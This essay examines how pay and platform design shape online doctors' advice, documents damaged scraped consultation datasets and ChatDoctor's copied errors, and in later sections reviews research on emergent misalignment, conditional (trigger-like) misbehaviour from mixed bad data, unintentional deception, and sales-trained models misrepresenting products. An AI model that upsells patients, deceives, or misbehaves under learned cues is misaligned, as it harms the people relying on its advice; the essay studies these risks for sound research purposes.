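Evidence is mixed on whether doctors in a hurry prescribe because agreeing is quicker than explaining a refusal. In the study I.M. Matters describes, visits took longer when doctors prescribed something other than an antibiotic than when they prescribed an antibiotic or nothing. On American Well, visits with a prescription were about 22 seconds (0.36 minutes) shorter. At Included Health, however, visits without a prescription were the shortest, and longer visits had slightly better ratings.

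In written consultations, patients seem to reward better habits. The actors in the study by Gong and colleagues were satisfied with 90% of consultations in which the first reply came within an hour, compared with 54% of the others. They also preferred doctors who wrote more. Faster doctors were no less accurate, and those who wrote more were usually more accurate, so ratings like these would encourage useful habits. But the actors weren't ill and had no particular drug in mind, and ratings are most likely to distort advice when patients want something specific that won't help them.

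Haodf's gifts reward a doctor more directly than stars do, but as reported earlier, their effect on the length of replies is small. In the gift study by Wang and colleagues, doubling the price of a gift went with only a few extra words per reply, and all the factors in the analysis together explained about 5% of the variation in length. Two annotators also separated medical information from emotional support, such as comfort and thanks, in 18,392 replies. An average reply contained about 39 words of information and fewer than 4 of support. Relative to those averages, support rose with the price of the gift nearly four times as steeply as information did. If gifts change what doctors write, much of the change may be in the emotional support they offer.

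### Free answers that lead to paid ones

Doctors sometimes answer for free in the hope of being paid later, which iCliniq's free first query was meant to encourage. Free consultations are also common among Haodf's junior doctors. In the Haodf records that Wang and colleagues analysed, at least a quarter of the prices for doctors with a primary title were zero. Those doctors also had the fewest consultations, with a median of 8 each, compared with 52 for senior doctors.

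Newcomers have good reason to advertise. *Analysis of Massive Online Medical Consultation Service Data* notes that about 20% of the doctors on a platform usually provide 80% of its consultations, leaving the rest to compete for attention. Doctors may also value a good reputation for its own sake. *The Association Between Linguistic Characteristics of Physicians’ Communication and Their Economic Returns* lists reputation alongside income as a benefit of working online.

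Doctors may also write free articles because of their paid work, rather than to win more of it. *What Influences Physicians' Online Knowledge Sharing?* starts from the idea that doctors with many consultations keep getting the same questions, so they publish a general answer to save time. A busy doctor with a long list of free articles would fit either explanation. Only records of what each doctor published and earned over time could show whether the articles or the paid work came first.

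It is also unclear whether free answers are worse. A doctor hoping to win a customer has reason both to impress and to hold something back for the paid consultation. Of the 175 consultations on public websites that Song and colleagues analysed, 50 were free, but the doctors who answered them were not offering samples of a more expensive service. A better test would be to send the same case to the same doctor twice, once free and once paid, and compare how much the doctor left out.

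### Companies that profit from the treatment

Some companies earn money only when a medical reviewer approves the customer's request. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) includes an interview with an American entrepreneur whose website helps drivers get a medical exemption to tint their car windows. The website promises a full refund to anyone who doesn't qualify, so the company loses money whenever the reviewer says no. A platform that charges per consultation keeps its fee even if the doctor refuses the request.

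The websites Semuels describes usually sell treatment for a single condition, such as hair loss, erectile dysfunction or excess weight. A customer fills in a form, a clinician reviews it within minutes or hours, and a partner pharmacy posts the drug, often on a repeat prescription. The customer and clinician may never speak. An Ohio clinician told Semuels about a patient with a body mass index of 18.7, near the bottom of the healthy range, who had obtained a weight-loss drug this way. Such stories show that bad prescriptions happen, but we can't tell from them how common they are.

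Northwestern Medicine's *Direct-to-Consumer Online Platforms Fail to Convey Risks of Testosterone Therapy* (2022) describes a more systematic test, in which Justin Dubin, a doctor, posed as a customer of seven American companies. He said he was 34, had low energy and a low sex drive, and was interested in having children. He completed each company's questionnaire, blood tests and first consultation. Guidelines advised against prescribing him testosterone, both because his level was normal and because the treatment can cause infertility.

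Six of the seven companies offered testosterone anyway. Only one asked about recent heart problems or plans for children. One company would treat only men with levels below 450 nanograms per decilitre, but the normal range is 264 to 916, so many healthy men would still qualify. Half of the companies aimed to raise the level above 1,000, which is higher than normal.

These results are worse than anything Song and colleagues found on Haodf, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Seven companies are too few for a reliable estimate of how common the practice is. Dubin also did not visit clinics that earned nothing from the drug, and some of them might have prescribed it too. The people who advised him were nurse practitioners, physician assistants or staff without a medical licence, so the study reflects how the companies organised care more than how doctors respond to incentives.

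Companies can profit from the drug or from the service around it. *Direct-to-Consumer Erectile Dysfunction Medications*, a review of the research on online sellers, found that these sellers often charge more for generic drugs than ordinary pharmacies do. The higher price may partly cover the consultation and delivery, but a company that recovers those costs this way still needs to sell the drug.

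Patients paid Done Global, a Californian company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a monthly fee for access to Adderall, an addictive stimulant. Pharmacies sold the pills, and Done made its money from the subscriptions, so it didn't need to profit from each pill. The US Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* alleges that the company had clinicians prescribe without a legitimate medical purpose to increase subscription revenue. The charges against the company are allegations, but in November 2025 a court convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing the drug.

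The evidence at their trial describes in unusual detail how a company can change medical decisions. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), Done limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people they did not believe had ADHD. After the first diagnosis, software generated refill requests that clinicians could sign without seeing the patient. Newsome reports in *ADHD Undone*, a 2026 psychiatry podcast episode, that the company paid clinicians for refills, not visits. Some who signed a prescription every 30 seconds received up to $60,000 a month.

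Done also dismissed or refused to hire clinicians who would not go along. A company can therefore change the advice its patients get without changing any clinician's mind. Cautious clinicians would hardly appear in Done's records, so a model trained on those records would prescribe too readily even if it averaged the remaining clinicians perfectly.

Prosecutors choose the worst cases, so the Done case is a poor guide to telemedicine in general. Many people benefit from companies that sell treatment. Turner, Churruca and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Direct‐to‐Consumer Telemedicine*, interviewed 13 Australians who had used subscription services for problems such as weight and skin care. The interviewees valued the convenience and the chance to avoid an embarrassing conversation, although more than half worried that the services might make it too easy to get unsuitable drugs. Australia's medical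 board now discourages doctors from prescribing based on a questionnaire alone and requires a real-time consultation. That should make the worst shortcuts harder to take, but the company will still earn more if the doctor prescribes.

HealthCareMagic, iCliniq and Haodf built their businesses mainly on charging for consultations, so their doctors may not have behaved like Done's clinicians. The evidence on drug sellers may be more relevant to companies that run medical chatbots, because one that also ran a pharmacy would have the same financial interest in recommending a drug as the testosterone companies had.

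### Measuring defensive advice

Frakes and Gruber measured defensive medicine in hospital care, but no comparable study exists for written online consultations, where researchers have mostly guessed at it. They have counted vague answers, refusals and follow-up visits, but each of these could have causes other than defensive medicine.

Song and colleagues propose that doctors may write vague prescriptions "to avoid risk", but did not test this. In the earlier study by Gong and colleagues, about 10% of the doctors recommended medication without specifying it, and another 35% named a suitable drug but left out the dose, the duration or both. Doctors might do this because they are worried about blame, but also because they are in a hurry, have reached a word limit or expect the patient to read the packet.

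The comparison with Haodf gives some reason to doubt that fear of blame is the main cause. Doctors on Haodf wrote appropriate prescriptions almost three times as often as doctors on the public websites, although both groups worked at similar hospitals. If fear of blame were the main cause, the difference would probably be smaller, unless doctors on the public websites faced a greater risk of complaints. Differences in effort seem at least as plausible a cause.

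Doctors can also protect themselves by declining to give advice. *In-Depth Examination of the Functionality and Performance of the Internet Hospital* reports that doctors on one Chinese hospital's platform refused 64,306 requests (16%) over three years, mainly because of their assessment of the patient's condition. Some conditions need a physical examination, so refusing may have been best for the patient. A refusal also leaves no medical answer to train on, so a dataset of completed consultations may omit some of the doctors' most cautious decisions.

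Follow-up visits are equally hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues cite a study from Stockholm in which people who saw a doctor online used primary care more over the next month than people who saw one in person. The online doctors may have referred patients to protect themselves, to win more business, or because they could not listen to a patient's chest remotely.

Standardized patients could help separate these motives. Researchers could send every doctor the same case but have half the actors mention having complained about a previous doctor. If doctors who heard about the complaint recommended more scans or referrals than the others, the difference would be a direct measure of defensive advice.

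## What the copied answers contain and what reappears in the model

In one public copy of conversations from the website iCliniq, a patient asks what causes sepsis (a dangerous infection that spreads through the body) in newborns. The doctor's entire reply there is "Hi. For further information consult a paediatrician online". Another patient, a woman bitten on both ankles by a cottonmouth, a venomous snake, asks about the swelling. The doctor expresses sympathy and invites her to consult a toxicologist online.

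The doctors probably wrote much more than the dataset contains. As copied, though, these replies look like crude upselling, and a model trained on them would learn to answer worried people with advertisements.

### Counting the empty replies

Among the first 100 conversations in this copy, 49 have a reply that gives no medical information and invites the patient to consult a specialist online. Five conversations appear six to eight times each, which inflates that figure. Of the 71 distinct conversations, 25 (35%) have such a reply. In one more, the doctor says that answers to a patient's questions about HIV will follow but gives none, and doesn't invite the patient to consult a specialist.

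The first 100 conversations are not a random sample, so the rate in the whole file could be quite different. The repeats still matter for training. A question about a nerve root appears eight times with the same empty reply, so a developer who did not remove duplicates would give that reply eight times as much weight in training.

Empty replies are much rarer in a public copy of iCliniq-10k, the set that Li and colleagues used to test ChatDoctor. Only 4 of 74 answers lack any medical content. The shortest answer in the file has 151 characters, so someone had probably filtered out the bare invitations by length. A filter like that doesn't catch replies padded with courtesies. In one of these, a doctor acknowledges a photograph of a sore tongue, hopes "this answer will help you", and suggests consulting a dentist online, but doesn't answer the question.

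### What the doctors originally wrote

iCliniq still publishes the original pages for at least four of the empty replies, and all four contain a medical answer. Patel (2016), in *What is the main reason for sepsis in a newborn?*, explained what sepsis is and listed three possible causes. A baby can breathe in meconium (its first stool) during delivery, or catch an infection in the intensive care unit or from someone who handles it.

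In iCliniq's *Why the absolute monocytes are low in my routine blood work?* (2018), the doctor writes "my opinion is as follows" and then lists four numbered points. The doctor explains that a low count of one type of white blood cell is harmless when the other counts are normal, and recommends repeating the test in three months. The dataset keeps the introductory phrase but omits everything between it and an invitation to consult a haematologist.

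The most misleading omission is from a reply to a 26-year-old who had passed blood and feared colon cancer. In *Every time I eat spicy food, I poop blood. Why?*, Guru (2018) thought haemorrhoids or another non-cancerous condition more likely, suggested a high-fibre diet, and told the patient to have a surgeon or gastroenterologist physically examine him. The dataset contains none of this advice, only an advertisement for another online consultation, with a general surgeon.

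The scraping program may have skipped text that the website had formatted as a list. Other replies in the dataset contain numbered points, but doctors may have typed those as ordinary text. This explanation fits the answers about sepsis and blood cells, which are numbered lists on the website. It fits the other two less well because both are now in ordinary paragraphs, though iCliniq may have reformatted them after the scrape.

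Alternatively, iCliniq may have added the medical content later. Its review team went over all four pages between 2023 and 2026, years after researchers first copied the site, and someone has certainly edited them. On the page about blood cells, the patient's question now ends with a doctor's sign-off, hoping that "this helps clear things up".

Later additions can't explain every case, because five of the 26 empty replies refer to text that is missing, such as opinions that should follow a colon or "the above questions". That text must have been there when the doctor wrote the reply, so lost text is the best explanation for at least some of the empty replies, and probably for most of them. The snake-bite reply remains uncertain because iCliniq's *snake bite* page doesn't list the question.

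The missing text was not always good advice. In iCliniq's *What does abutment of the nerve root mean?*, the doctor explains that a spinal disc is touching the nerve and says that a torn disc will need surgery sooner or later. The patient then writes back many times. A neurosurgeon who has seen the patient in person advises physiotherapy instead, but the online doctor keeps urging surgery. The dataset omits both the explanation and the disagreement.

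### Who wrote the invitations

The invitations look like the platform's template text rather than the doctors' own words. They follow a few fixed patterns in which only the specialist changes, and many end in a typed arrow, as a link might. The specialist sometimes doesn't fit the complaint. A patient with a persistent wet feeling inside the anus is told to return "to a cosmetologist online", which suggests that software filled in the specialty from a list.

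The person who asked was already consulting a doctor online, so the invitation also makes little sense as advice to them and more sense as an advertisement to people who find the page later through a search. The four original pages no longer contain these lines, but outside the answers they have general prompts to consult a doctor.

Counting the invitations is therefore a poor way to measure how pay changes what doctors write. But template text can carry a platform's sales goals into the training data even if every doctor ignores those goals. The scraping made this worse by removing much of the medical advice around the template.

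HealthCareMagic's data contain a different kind of invitation, apparently written by a doctor. In a training collection that mixes the site's conversations with exam questions, 2 of 17 HealthCareMagic answers end by telling the patient to use a link for more of "my help" or "my assistance". Both begin with the same garbled sentence about understanding the patient's concerns, so one doctor probably wrote both, reusing a stock opening and ending.

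This is closer to the behaviour that critics of copying expect, because the doctor was promoting their own services. But the link breaks off after "http", so it is unclear whether it led to a paid consultation or to one of HealthCareMagic's free follow-up questions. Both answers gave some advice before the link. Seventeen answers are far too few to estimate how common such endings are, and a single busy doctor could have written a large share of them.

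### How the chatbot's name damaged the data

In both datasets, the word "ChatDoctor" also appears in the middle of medical terms and in place of ordinary words. Li and colleagues, or whoever prepared the files for them, seem to have introduced this error while removing doctors' names.

| Text in the iCliniq data | What the doctor probably wrote |
|---|---|
| "lactic acid dehy ChatDoctor" | lactic acid dehydrogenase, an enzyme |
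| "Pseudoephe ChatDoctor" | pseudoephedrine, a decongestant |
| "Some chil ChatDoctor" | some children |
| "continue the ChatDoctor" | continue the drops |
| "Meanwhile, ChatDoctor" | meanwhile, drink plenty of water |

All the probable originals contain the letters "dr". The most likely explanation is that a program searched for "dr" in upper or lower case, then replaced everything from there to the next full stop with the chatbot's name. This would also explain why the rest of the sentence is usually missing. The sentence about the enzyme, for example, has lost its closing bracket along with whatever the doctor went on to write.

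The words "drugs", "drops", "drinks" and "dressings" all contain "dr", so the error removed a good deal of practical advice. At least 14 of the 74 iCliniq answers are damaged this way, based on only about the first 320 characters of each. Six of the 17 HealthCareMagic answers, which were checked in full, have the same damage.

The same program probably left some doctors' names in place. Where an answer gave "Dr." and a surname, the program would have stopped at the full stop after "Dr.", replacing the title but not the name. One of the 17 HealthCareMagic answers does end with "Chat Doctor" followed by a surname and a medical degree.

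This accidental error helps researchers studying imitation trace what a model learned from these datasets. No doctor would write "dehy ChatDoctor", and a general model would have had almost no chance to see such a phrase before the datasets existed. If a model trained on the data produces similar errors, it almost certainly learned them there.

### The same errors in ChatDoctor's answers

The public copy of iCliniq-10k includes the answers that ChatDoctor and ChatGPT gave to the same patients. The table shows how often three features appear in about the first 320 characters of each answer, so the true number of damaged answers may be higher.

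| Out of 74 answers | iCliniq's doctors | ChatDoctor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomes the patient to "Chat Doctor" | 34 | 22 | 0 |
| Has the name in place of a medical or ordinary word | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Begins with a numbered point | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The iCliniq answers in the first column were used only to test ChatDoctor, but the HealthCareMagic answers it was trained on have similar greetings. Eight of the 17 HealthCareMagic answers thank the patient for using "Chat Doctor" or welcome them to it, where the doctors had presumably named HealthCareMagic.

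The greetings are weaker evidence than the broken words because ChatDoctor's operator could have caused them. If the model's instructions said that its name was ChatDoctor, it might have welcomed patients to a forum of that name without copying the greeting from its training data. No sensible instruction would explain the broken words, however. Asked about brown marks on a baby's skin, ChatDoctor said the parents could apply "a cream containing HY Chat Doctor", presumably meaning hydroquinone or hydrocortisone. It also told a patient with a cold and blocked ears to use "saline nasal Chat Doctor", where the doctors in its training data would have written "drops".

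In both answers, a full stop comes immediately after the name, as in the damaged data. In the third case, ChatDoctor suggested measuring "beta-ChatDoctor levels" in a woman whose period was late, apparently in place of beta-hCG, a pregnancy hormone. The term hCG does not contain "dr", so either another replacement had damaged it in the training data, or the model had extended the error to a new word.

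ChatDoctor also seems to have copied a particular doctor's introduction. Four of the 74 answers include an introduction with the same first name, followed by different versions of a surname, and one of them adds "a general surgeon, and cancer specialist". The model could have learned this from a doctor who used the same introduction in thousands of answers. The name also shows that the attempt to remove identities partly failed.

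Some of ChatDoctor's style did not come from the doctors. Thirty-three of its answers begin with a numbered point, but none of the 74 iCliniq answers or 17 HealthCareMagic answers do. This pattern may come from its earlier general training or from the instructions it received during the test. ChatDoctor also spelled "hydrocele" and "syndrome" correctly, so it could still spell words containing "dr". Fine-tuning added the doctors' writing patterns without fully replacing the model's existing ones.

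### Wording and judgement

The broken words show that ChatDoctor learned wording from its training data, including errors that served no purpose, but they don't show that it learned the doctors' judgement, good or bad. A greeting can be the same for any illness, so the training data contains thousands of nearly identical examples. Whether to reassure a patient or send them to hospital depends on details that vary between patients, so the model has far fewer examples of each kind of case to learn from.

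Some of ChatDoctor's answers contain alarming diagnoses, which the model could have produced for several reasons. A pregnant woman described pain and light bleeding after a scan had shown a very early pregnancy. The iCliniq doctor suspected a threatened miscarriage and recommended rest and medication, while ChatDoctor said her uterus seemed to have ruptured, which is extremely rare at that stage. Another patient felt brief flashes of numbness at the temple on some mornings. The iCliniq doctor did not think this was typical of any neurological disorder. ChatDoctor opened with the forum greeting, suggested "some form of brain problem" and recommended a psychiatrist.

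ChatDoctor may have copied HealthCareMagic doctors who would rather mention a serious illness than miss one. But it was also a small model with limited medical knowledge, and such a model could make the same mistakes after training on answers from doctors who had no fear of blame. Because alarming advice has several possible causes, it can't show on its own that the model copied defensive doctors. To trace defensive advice in the same way, researchers would need a form of it that appears in one dataset and nowhere else.

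### Scoring against damaged answers

Template text and missing advice also affect how developers judge their models. In the usual form of the similarity score that Li and colleagues used, recall weights every word of the doctor's answer equally, whether it is part of the diagnosis or an advertisement.

One iCliniq answer, to a man whose testicle had shrunk after mumps, is 40 words long. Twenty explain that mumps can inflame the testicles. The other 20 are a greeting, an expression of understanding, "Take care" and an invitation to consult a sexologist online. A chatbot could therefore match half of the answer without mentioning mumps.

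When the doctor's answer is damaged, the worse reply can score higher. One patient asked why their platelet count was 1,314, nearly three times the upper limit of normal. (Platelets are the blood cells that form clots.) The doctor's reply on iCliniq tells the patient to see a physician "keeping these points in mind", but the points are missing. ChatGPT said the count was extremely high and began listing possible causes. ChatDoctor welcomed the patient, explained what platelets are, and started with the causes of a low count. Its greeting is closer to the doctor's than ChatGPT's is, but its advice is less relevant.

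Greetings alone might account for much of ChatDoctor's small lead over ChatGPT. In 13 of the 74 conversations, both ChatDoctor and the iCliniq doctor welcomed the patient to "Chat Doctor". Suppose the greeting takes up 6 words of an 80-word answer, and that each of these words scores 1 when both answers contain the greeting and 0.8 otherwise. The shared greetings would then raise ChatDoctor's average score by:

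(13 ÷ 74) × (6 ÷ 80) × (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.0026

ChatDoctor's lead in F1, the combined score, was 0.0040. The answer length and the 0.8 used in the calculation are invented, and Li and colleagues may have removed the greetings before scoring. Still, the calculation shows that a lead this small is weak evidence of better medical advice.

ChatDoctor had little opportunity to learn iCliniq's invitations. The risk is greater with *MedDialog*, whose English part combines the two sites. (Hugging Face's dataset card also names a third source, HealthTap, in one place but not in others.) A developer who trains a model on some of these conversations and tests it on the rest could teach it to give the invitation and then give it a higher score for doing so. On the sepsis question, a model that only invited the patient to consult a paediatrician online would get a perfect score, and Patel's original answer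 would get a lower one, because the test would compare both with the damaged copy of Patel's answer.

### Where the data are still in use

The empty replies also appear in newer training sets. *alpaca medic*, a public collection of fine-tuning examples, includes the question about the nerve root and its answer, both without capital letters or punctuation. The answer, which a model is meant to imitate, is the doctor's offer of help followed by the invitation to consult a neurologist online.

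Researchers also still use online consultations to test current models. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, 19 of them from online consultations between patients and doctors. It took the correct answers from the original datasets without having clinicians recheck them, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The main article doesn't list the consultation websites, so it is unclear how many of the answers have faults like iCliniq's.

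Models scored poorly when they had to write an answer rather than choose a label. Without examples to follow, the best model on question answering scored 18.4 out of 100. Wu and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models struggle to produce clinical text. They may well be right, but a good model would also score badly if the reference answer had lost its medical content.

In BRIDGE, 91 of the 95 models had a higher overall score when they were shown five worked examples before each task. Many of the tasks involve labelling or extracting text, where examples help by making the required format clear. In a consultation task, the examples could also show the model how the platform's doctors greet patients and end their answers. The model could then imitate the platform's template without fine-tuning, and its score could rise even if its medical advice had not improved.

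## Does a model learn the wording or the motive?

A model trained on platform doctors' answers would almost certainly learn their wording, and would probably learn which kinds of patient get a referral or a sales pitch. There is much less evidence that it would start to favour sellers on other subjects. Narrow training has made models behave badly across many subjects, but mostly when the training answers were all wrong and written by another language model.

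### Three things a model could learn

The simplest possibility is that the model repeats phrases, as ChatDoctor did when it copied broken words from its training data. A model that learned only phrases would invite patients to consult a specialist online even if its operator offered no such service.

The model could also learn when doctors refer patients or sell to them. Suppose doctors add a sales pitch to 60% of their answers about long-term skin conditions, which bring repeat business, but to only 10% of those about insect bites. Training would push the model towards the same two rates. The model needs no information about money to learn this pattern, because it can predict from the patient's question how likely a pitch is.

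The most worrying possibility is that the model learns a general tendency to put the seller first across many subjects. Such a model might play down a laptop's faults because the shop running the chatbot also makes the laptop. "Motive" here refers to this pattern of behavior, whether or not the model wants anything.

On a typical patient's question, all three would produce much the same answer. They differ on questions unlike the training data:

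| Question | Repeats phrases | Has learned when doctors sell | Puts the seller first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient has a long-term skin condition | Stock invitation | Invitation, more often than for an insect bite | Invitation, perhaps in new words |
| The same patient, on a site where follow-ups are free and only surgery earns money | Stock invitation | Invitation to a follow-up | Steers towards surgery |
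| A shopper asks a shop's chatbot about laptops | Nothing, or a misplaced invitation | Ordinary advice | Favours the shop's own brand |

The question about surgery is the most useful test because it separates money from the circumstances that usually go with it. Any such test would also need a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, because most models in the flight experiment already favoured a sponsor with a little encouragement, though nobody had fine-tuned them on doctors' answers.

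### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and others found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It also appeared in quite small models. One with 14 billion parameters could give harmful answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent, according to a summary by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

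Wang's team at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers, then asked each copy 44 test questions, on topics ranging from hangovers to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged whether the replies showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

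When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Repeated phrases are a poor explanation for the bad suggestions, since car advice is unlikely to mention bank robbery.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This program breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the largest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the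 badly trained copies behave better.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening one that gives bad advice lowers the training penalty on thousands of bad examples at once, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. Training on answers written to sell could strengthen a salesperson character in the same way, since ordinary text contains plenty of salespeople. But the OpenAI tests measured malice and lawbreaking, so they would not have detected a model that recommended too many follow-up consultations.

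Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives to the character explanation. The model may be responding to the intent or context the examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a single bad character is responsible. It compares the directions in which different kinds of bad training shift a model's internal activity. In one model, the shifts from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The model may therefore have learned to give bad advice rather than to be bad in general. If selling spreads in the same way, a medical model's sales habit would be more likely to affect its financial advice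 than its code.

It is also unclear how often the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. Stopping training early usually prevented it with little loss of performance on the task. However, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found it in all four models they trained on subtly harmful medical advice, none with more than 27 billion parameters. Those models gave misaligned answers to 21–35% of test questions. Differences in the training data or in what counted as consistent could explain the conflicting results, but a developer can't assume a small model is safe.

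### Mild faults and mixed data

Platform doctors' answers are mostly sound and at worst mildly slanted. In the standardized-patient study, Haodf's doctors diagnosed correctly in about 92% of the consultations analysed. Training on such answers gives a model far more good examples than training entirely on bad advice.

Making the bad advice subtler does not seem to prevent the problem. In the OpenAI experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because obviously wrong answers led to more absurd replies, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. The subtle answers were also all wrong, even if they sounded plausible.

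Experiments that mix bad answers with good ones are a closer comparison to the platforms' data. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, whereas with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. With 5% bad data, the models passed the test, but the feature linked to dubious characters was already more active. That could be an early warning, though it would affect patients only if the models' answers also changed.

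In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed still smaller amounts of bad medical advice into about 10,000 ordinary training examples and tested whether the models' final answers contradicted their own reasoning.

| Bad advice as a share of the ordinary data | Deceptive answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Deceptive answers, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | not reported | 22.8% |
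| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | not reported |

Qwen became steadily more deceptive, while Llama showed no clear trend. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise at 2% amounts to roughly seven extra deceptive answers and could be chance. On a separate honesty test, Hu and colleagues report that adding 1% bad advice lowered Qwen's score by a quarter and Llama's by 8%. Very small amounts of bad advice may do harm, but how much seems to depend heavily on the model.

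An experiment with recipes comes closest to testing whether a model learns when to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the model general questions, both with and without a reference to fish or the sea.

When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. This result falls between the second and third possibilities, because the bad behaviour spread beyond recipes, but only to settings that resembled the bad examples.

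Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o did well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to format them as Python code.

So good results on general questions are only limited reassurance about a medical chatbot. A model trained on platform answers could give neutral advice about laptops and still make a sales pitch whenever a question reads like a message to a health website, which is how patients are likely to write. Tests should therefore include questions written in the platform's style. But the pattern in the recipe experiment was unusually easy to learn because fish always meant poison, whereas doctors' sales pitches are tied much more loosely to the patient's complaint.

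The overall share of bad answers may also matter less than which answers they are. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of 5,900 examples of bad career advice contributed to a model's misalignment. Training on all of them produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Training on a selected 5%, or about 295 examples, produced up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A few blatant sales pitches might likewise affect a model more than thousands of mild ones. But those small sets contained only bad advice, whereas a platform dataset would also contain good advice to counteract it.

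Good advice can quickly counteract bad training. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct health advice for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, even though the good examples had nothing to do with code. Most platform answers are sound, so they may stop a broad disposition from forming.

Good data may sometimes confine bad behavior to certain settings without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and further trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models could then pass the standard test but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code.

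### Answers written by people

Language models wrote the bad advice in all of these experiments, whereas people wrote the answers on HealthCareMagic and Haodf. This difference may be important, because Vetter and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on human-written data.

Researchers searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. They had a language model write a matching question for each document and tidy the text without changing its meaning, then fine-tuned three models on the resulting pairs. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned models on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same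 documents as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer incoherent answers.

OpenAI's tests on human data suggest the same thing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong answers to maths problems, on real code with security flaws, and on other flawed answers. Some of the models became misaligned, but they also became incoherent. Once the team excluded the incoherent models, misalignment was below 1%, and the feature for dubious characters was not very active.

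These results make it less likely that ordinary doctors' answers would give a model a broad disposition to sell. They are not conclusive, because web stories are a poor match for a chatbot's usual format, and people who get a maths problem wrong are not trying to profit from it. Doctors' answers do match that format and may share a consistent slant.

Many developers also have a language model rewrite doctors' answers before training. Light editing did not cause the problem in either study, and in OpenAI's tests it made the models more coherent and less misaligned. HuatuoGPT's developers made larger changes, making the doctors' answers fuller and friendlier. It is unclear whether answers rewritten in that way count as human-written data for this purpose.

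### Training on what sells

A developer can also train a model directly on sales, as an operator might, rather than on doctors' answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

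The method was ordinary imitation learning, except that customers selected the demonstrations. A paid platform does something similar if most of its answers come from the doctors that patients choose most often.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
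| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, original | | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the Llama model. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. Both rises in deception are relative to very low starting rates. With 1,024 products in the test, a 14% rise means about 27 misleading pitches, up from 23.

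Misrepresentation increased in all four comparisons, so the effect may well be real, but it is small. The increase also doesn't seem to explain the sales. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half after training on winning pitches, while its success with customers hardly changed. Llama became better at selling, and real people preferred its new descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou looked for deception only in sales pitches, where the model's task was to sell. Their experiment is therefore evidence that selecting for sales can make sales pitches less honest, but it does not test whether a model would start selling to someone who had only asked for help.

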